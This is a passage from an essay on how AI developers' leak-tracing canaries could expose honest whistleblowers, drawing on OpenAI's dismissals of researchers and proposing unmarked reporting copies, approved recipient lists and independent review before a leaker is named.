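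Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" and unsure what they were allowed to say. They have an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. The fear is plausible, though, because employees who don't know which conversation got a colleague fired may avoid all similar ones. In 2024, OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

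Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers by 13 November. They also said, citing The New York Times, that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face incident that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly for the models to ship on time.

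If that account is right, the employees raised the problem internally and the company didn't act on it. An employee in that position might next go to a regulator or journalist. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Canaries that exposed every unauthorised source would strengthen that control.

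The three had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR, but in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements for METR and three other organisations to work inside the company. The organisations can publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

### Keeping canaries out of reporting channels

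A developer could reduce the danger to honest reporters by keeping canaries out of its reporting systems. The reporting form and its instructions would contain no beacons or false links. Staff who receive a document would remove any hidden marks from it before anyone else saw it, and the security team would have no access to the originals.

Removing marks from the wording is harder, because the staff may not know which phrases differ between copies. The reporting office could instead keep an unmarked copy of each safety document. An employee would then only need to name the document, and the office would send its unmarked copy to the regulator.

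If a company office gave employees unmarked copies of a report, a spy could claim to be preparing a complaint, get a copy and sell it. If the office instead sends the unmarked copy directly to the regulator, the spy never receives it. But this rule wouldn't protect honest employees who send the regulator their own marked copies, as some may do because they distrust an office run by the company they are reporting.

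### A list of approved outside recipients

The developer could therefore publish a list of people and organisations that employees may contact, and promise not to trace material that reaches them. The list would include regulators, lawmakers, employees' own lawyers and named evaluators such as METR. For evaluators, it would need to specify what employees may share and through which channel. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules of this kind so employees wouldn't have to guess.

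A policy that allowed disclosures to only three named agencies could break the law, because SB 53 bars a developer from preventing protected disclosures to any federal authority. It would be safer to approve every government authority and list only private organisations by name.

If sending a document to a recipient on the approved list protected every copy of it, a spy could email an incident report to the attorney general and then sell the same report. The promise not to investigate should therefore cover only the recipient's copy, so the developer could still investigate if the report turned up at a competitor.

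But it might then be unclear who leaked the report, since the competitor could have got it from someone at the regulator. The developer could avoid this in planned work with evaluators by giving each organisation its own marked copy. If METR's copy leaked, the mark would point to METR, not to the employee who had sent it there. This wouldn't help with confidential reports to regulators, because the developer wouldn't know about them in advance.

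A dishonest employee at an approved evaluator is a harder problem, because a spy at the developer could pass that person sensitive material under cover of a legitimate project, and the list of approved evaluators would make the contact look innocent. The developer would need to limit and record what it shared, which would also protect an honest employee later accused of sharing too much.

The list can't easily include journalists, since approving them would allow almost any leak. An employee who goes to the press would have to depend on the next safeguard.

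### Independent review before anyone learns the name

A developer can number each copy and have a reviewer outside the security team hold the table that links numbers to people. The reviewer could be a retired judge or a lawyer who doesn't otherwise work for the company. When a marked text appears, the security team can read the number, but to get the name it must tell the reviewer where it found the text and what harm the leak could do. The reviewer releases the name only if the disclosure doesn't appear to be protected.

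The access logs need similar treatment, because if only one person opened a report before it leaked, the security team can guess who leaked it without the table.

A spy caught this way could easily claim to have been warning the public. The reviewer can check that claim against what leaked and where it went. It is consistent with a two-page account of a failed safety test sent to a regulator, but not with a training recipe found at a competitor. Evidence that the spy was paid would weaken it further. The reviewer shouldn't simply ask the regulator whether it has received a complaint, because asking could expose someone.

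Some spies will also make genuine reports. The Defend Trade Secrets Act grants immunity for disclosures made "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation, so a spy with mixed purposes may lose it. Protection under SB 53 and the EU directive depends on what the person reasonably believed, not on their motive. A spy could therefore be protected for telling the attorney general about a real danger and still face prosecution for selling the same file, so the reviewer has to judge each disclosure separately.

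A reviewer would sometimes expose a protected reporter or clear a spy by mistake. Suppose marks in safety documents lead to ten people, of whom eight were giving a protected warning and two are spies. If the reviewer recognises 90 per cent of the protected reporters but wrongly believes 30 per cent of the spies, the company will learn the names of 0.8 reporters and 1.4 spies on average. About 64 per cent of the people named would be spies, compared with 20 per cent without a review, but the review would miss an average of 0.6 spies.

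Taking a week to review the leak of a marked incident report does little harm because the report is already out, but a week is far too long when someone is trying a decoy key to the weight storage. In that case, the developer could block the account at once and review the case afterwards. Reporting a danger seldom requires using somebody else's key, but an employee might try one to prove that security is weak. That person would also need a chance to explain before the company treated them as a thief.
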